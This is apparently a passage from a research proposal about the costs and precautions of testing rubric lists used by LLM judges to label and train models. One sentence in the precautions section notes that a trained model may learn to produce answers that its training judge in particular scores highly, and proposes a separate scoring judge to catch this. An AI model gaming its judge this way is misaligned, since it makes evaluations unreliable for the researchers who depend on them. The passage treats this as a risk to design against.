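Testing the labels is cheap. In the rubric repair experiment, about 130,000 judge calls cost $237. Running the five lists and four extra paraphrases twice each on 2,000 pairs would take 36,000 calls and cost about $66 at the same rate. Long answers or a more expensive judge would raise the cost, but probably not enough to make the test unaffordable.

Training costs more. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge fees for a short training run of a 4-billion-parameter model on roughly 320 prompts. Testing five lists with five seeds each would take 25 such runs and cost about $300 in judge fees, plus computing. A university group could afford this, but the results might not hold for a much larger model. The editors' time could easily be the largest expense, especially with two groups of editors.

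Some precautions take almost no effort. Editors shouldn't see the test pairs, and researchers shouldn't tell the people or models scoring the answers which list each trained model used. The judge that scores the finished models should differ from the one that supplied the training labels, because a model may have learned to produce answers that the training judge in particular scores highly. Researchers should also decide in advance when to stop training. *Autorubric* reports the best of ten saved versions of its model, chosen on the same prompts that produced the reported score. If researchers chose the best version for each list this way, chance could decide a close comparison.

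The researchers should also name their main comparison before they start, because with five lists and four levels of outcome, some differences could easily appear by chance. In the rubric repair experiment, Han and Kim chose nine comparisons in advance. One of them, on medical conversations, showed a small fall in agreement with physicians after the edits, and its interval excluded zero. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the fall was no longer statistically significant, and they didn't report it as a real decline.
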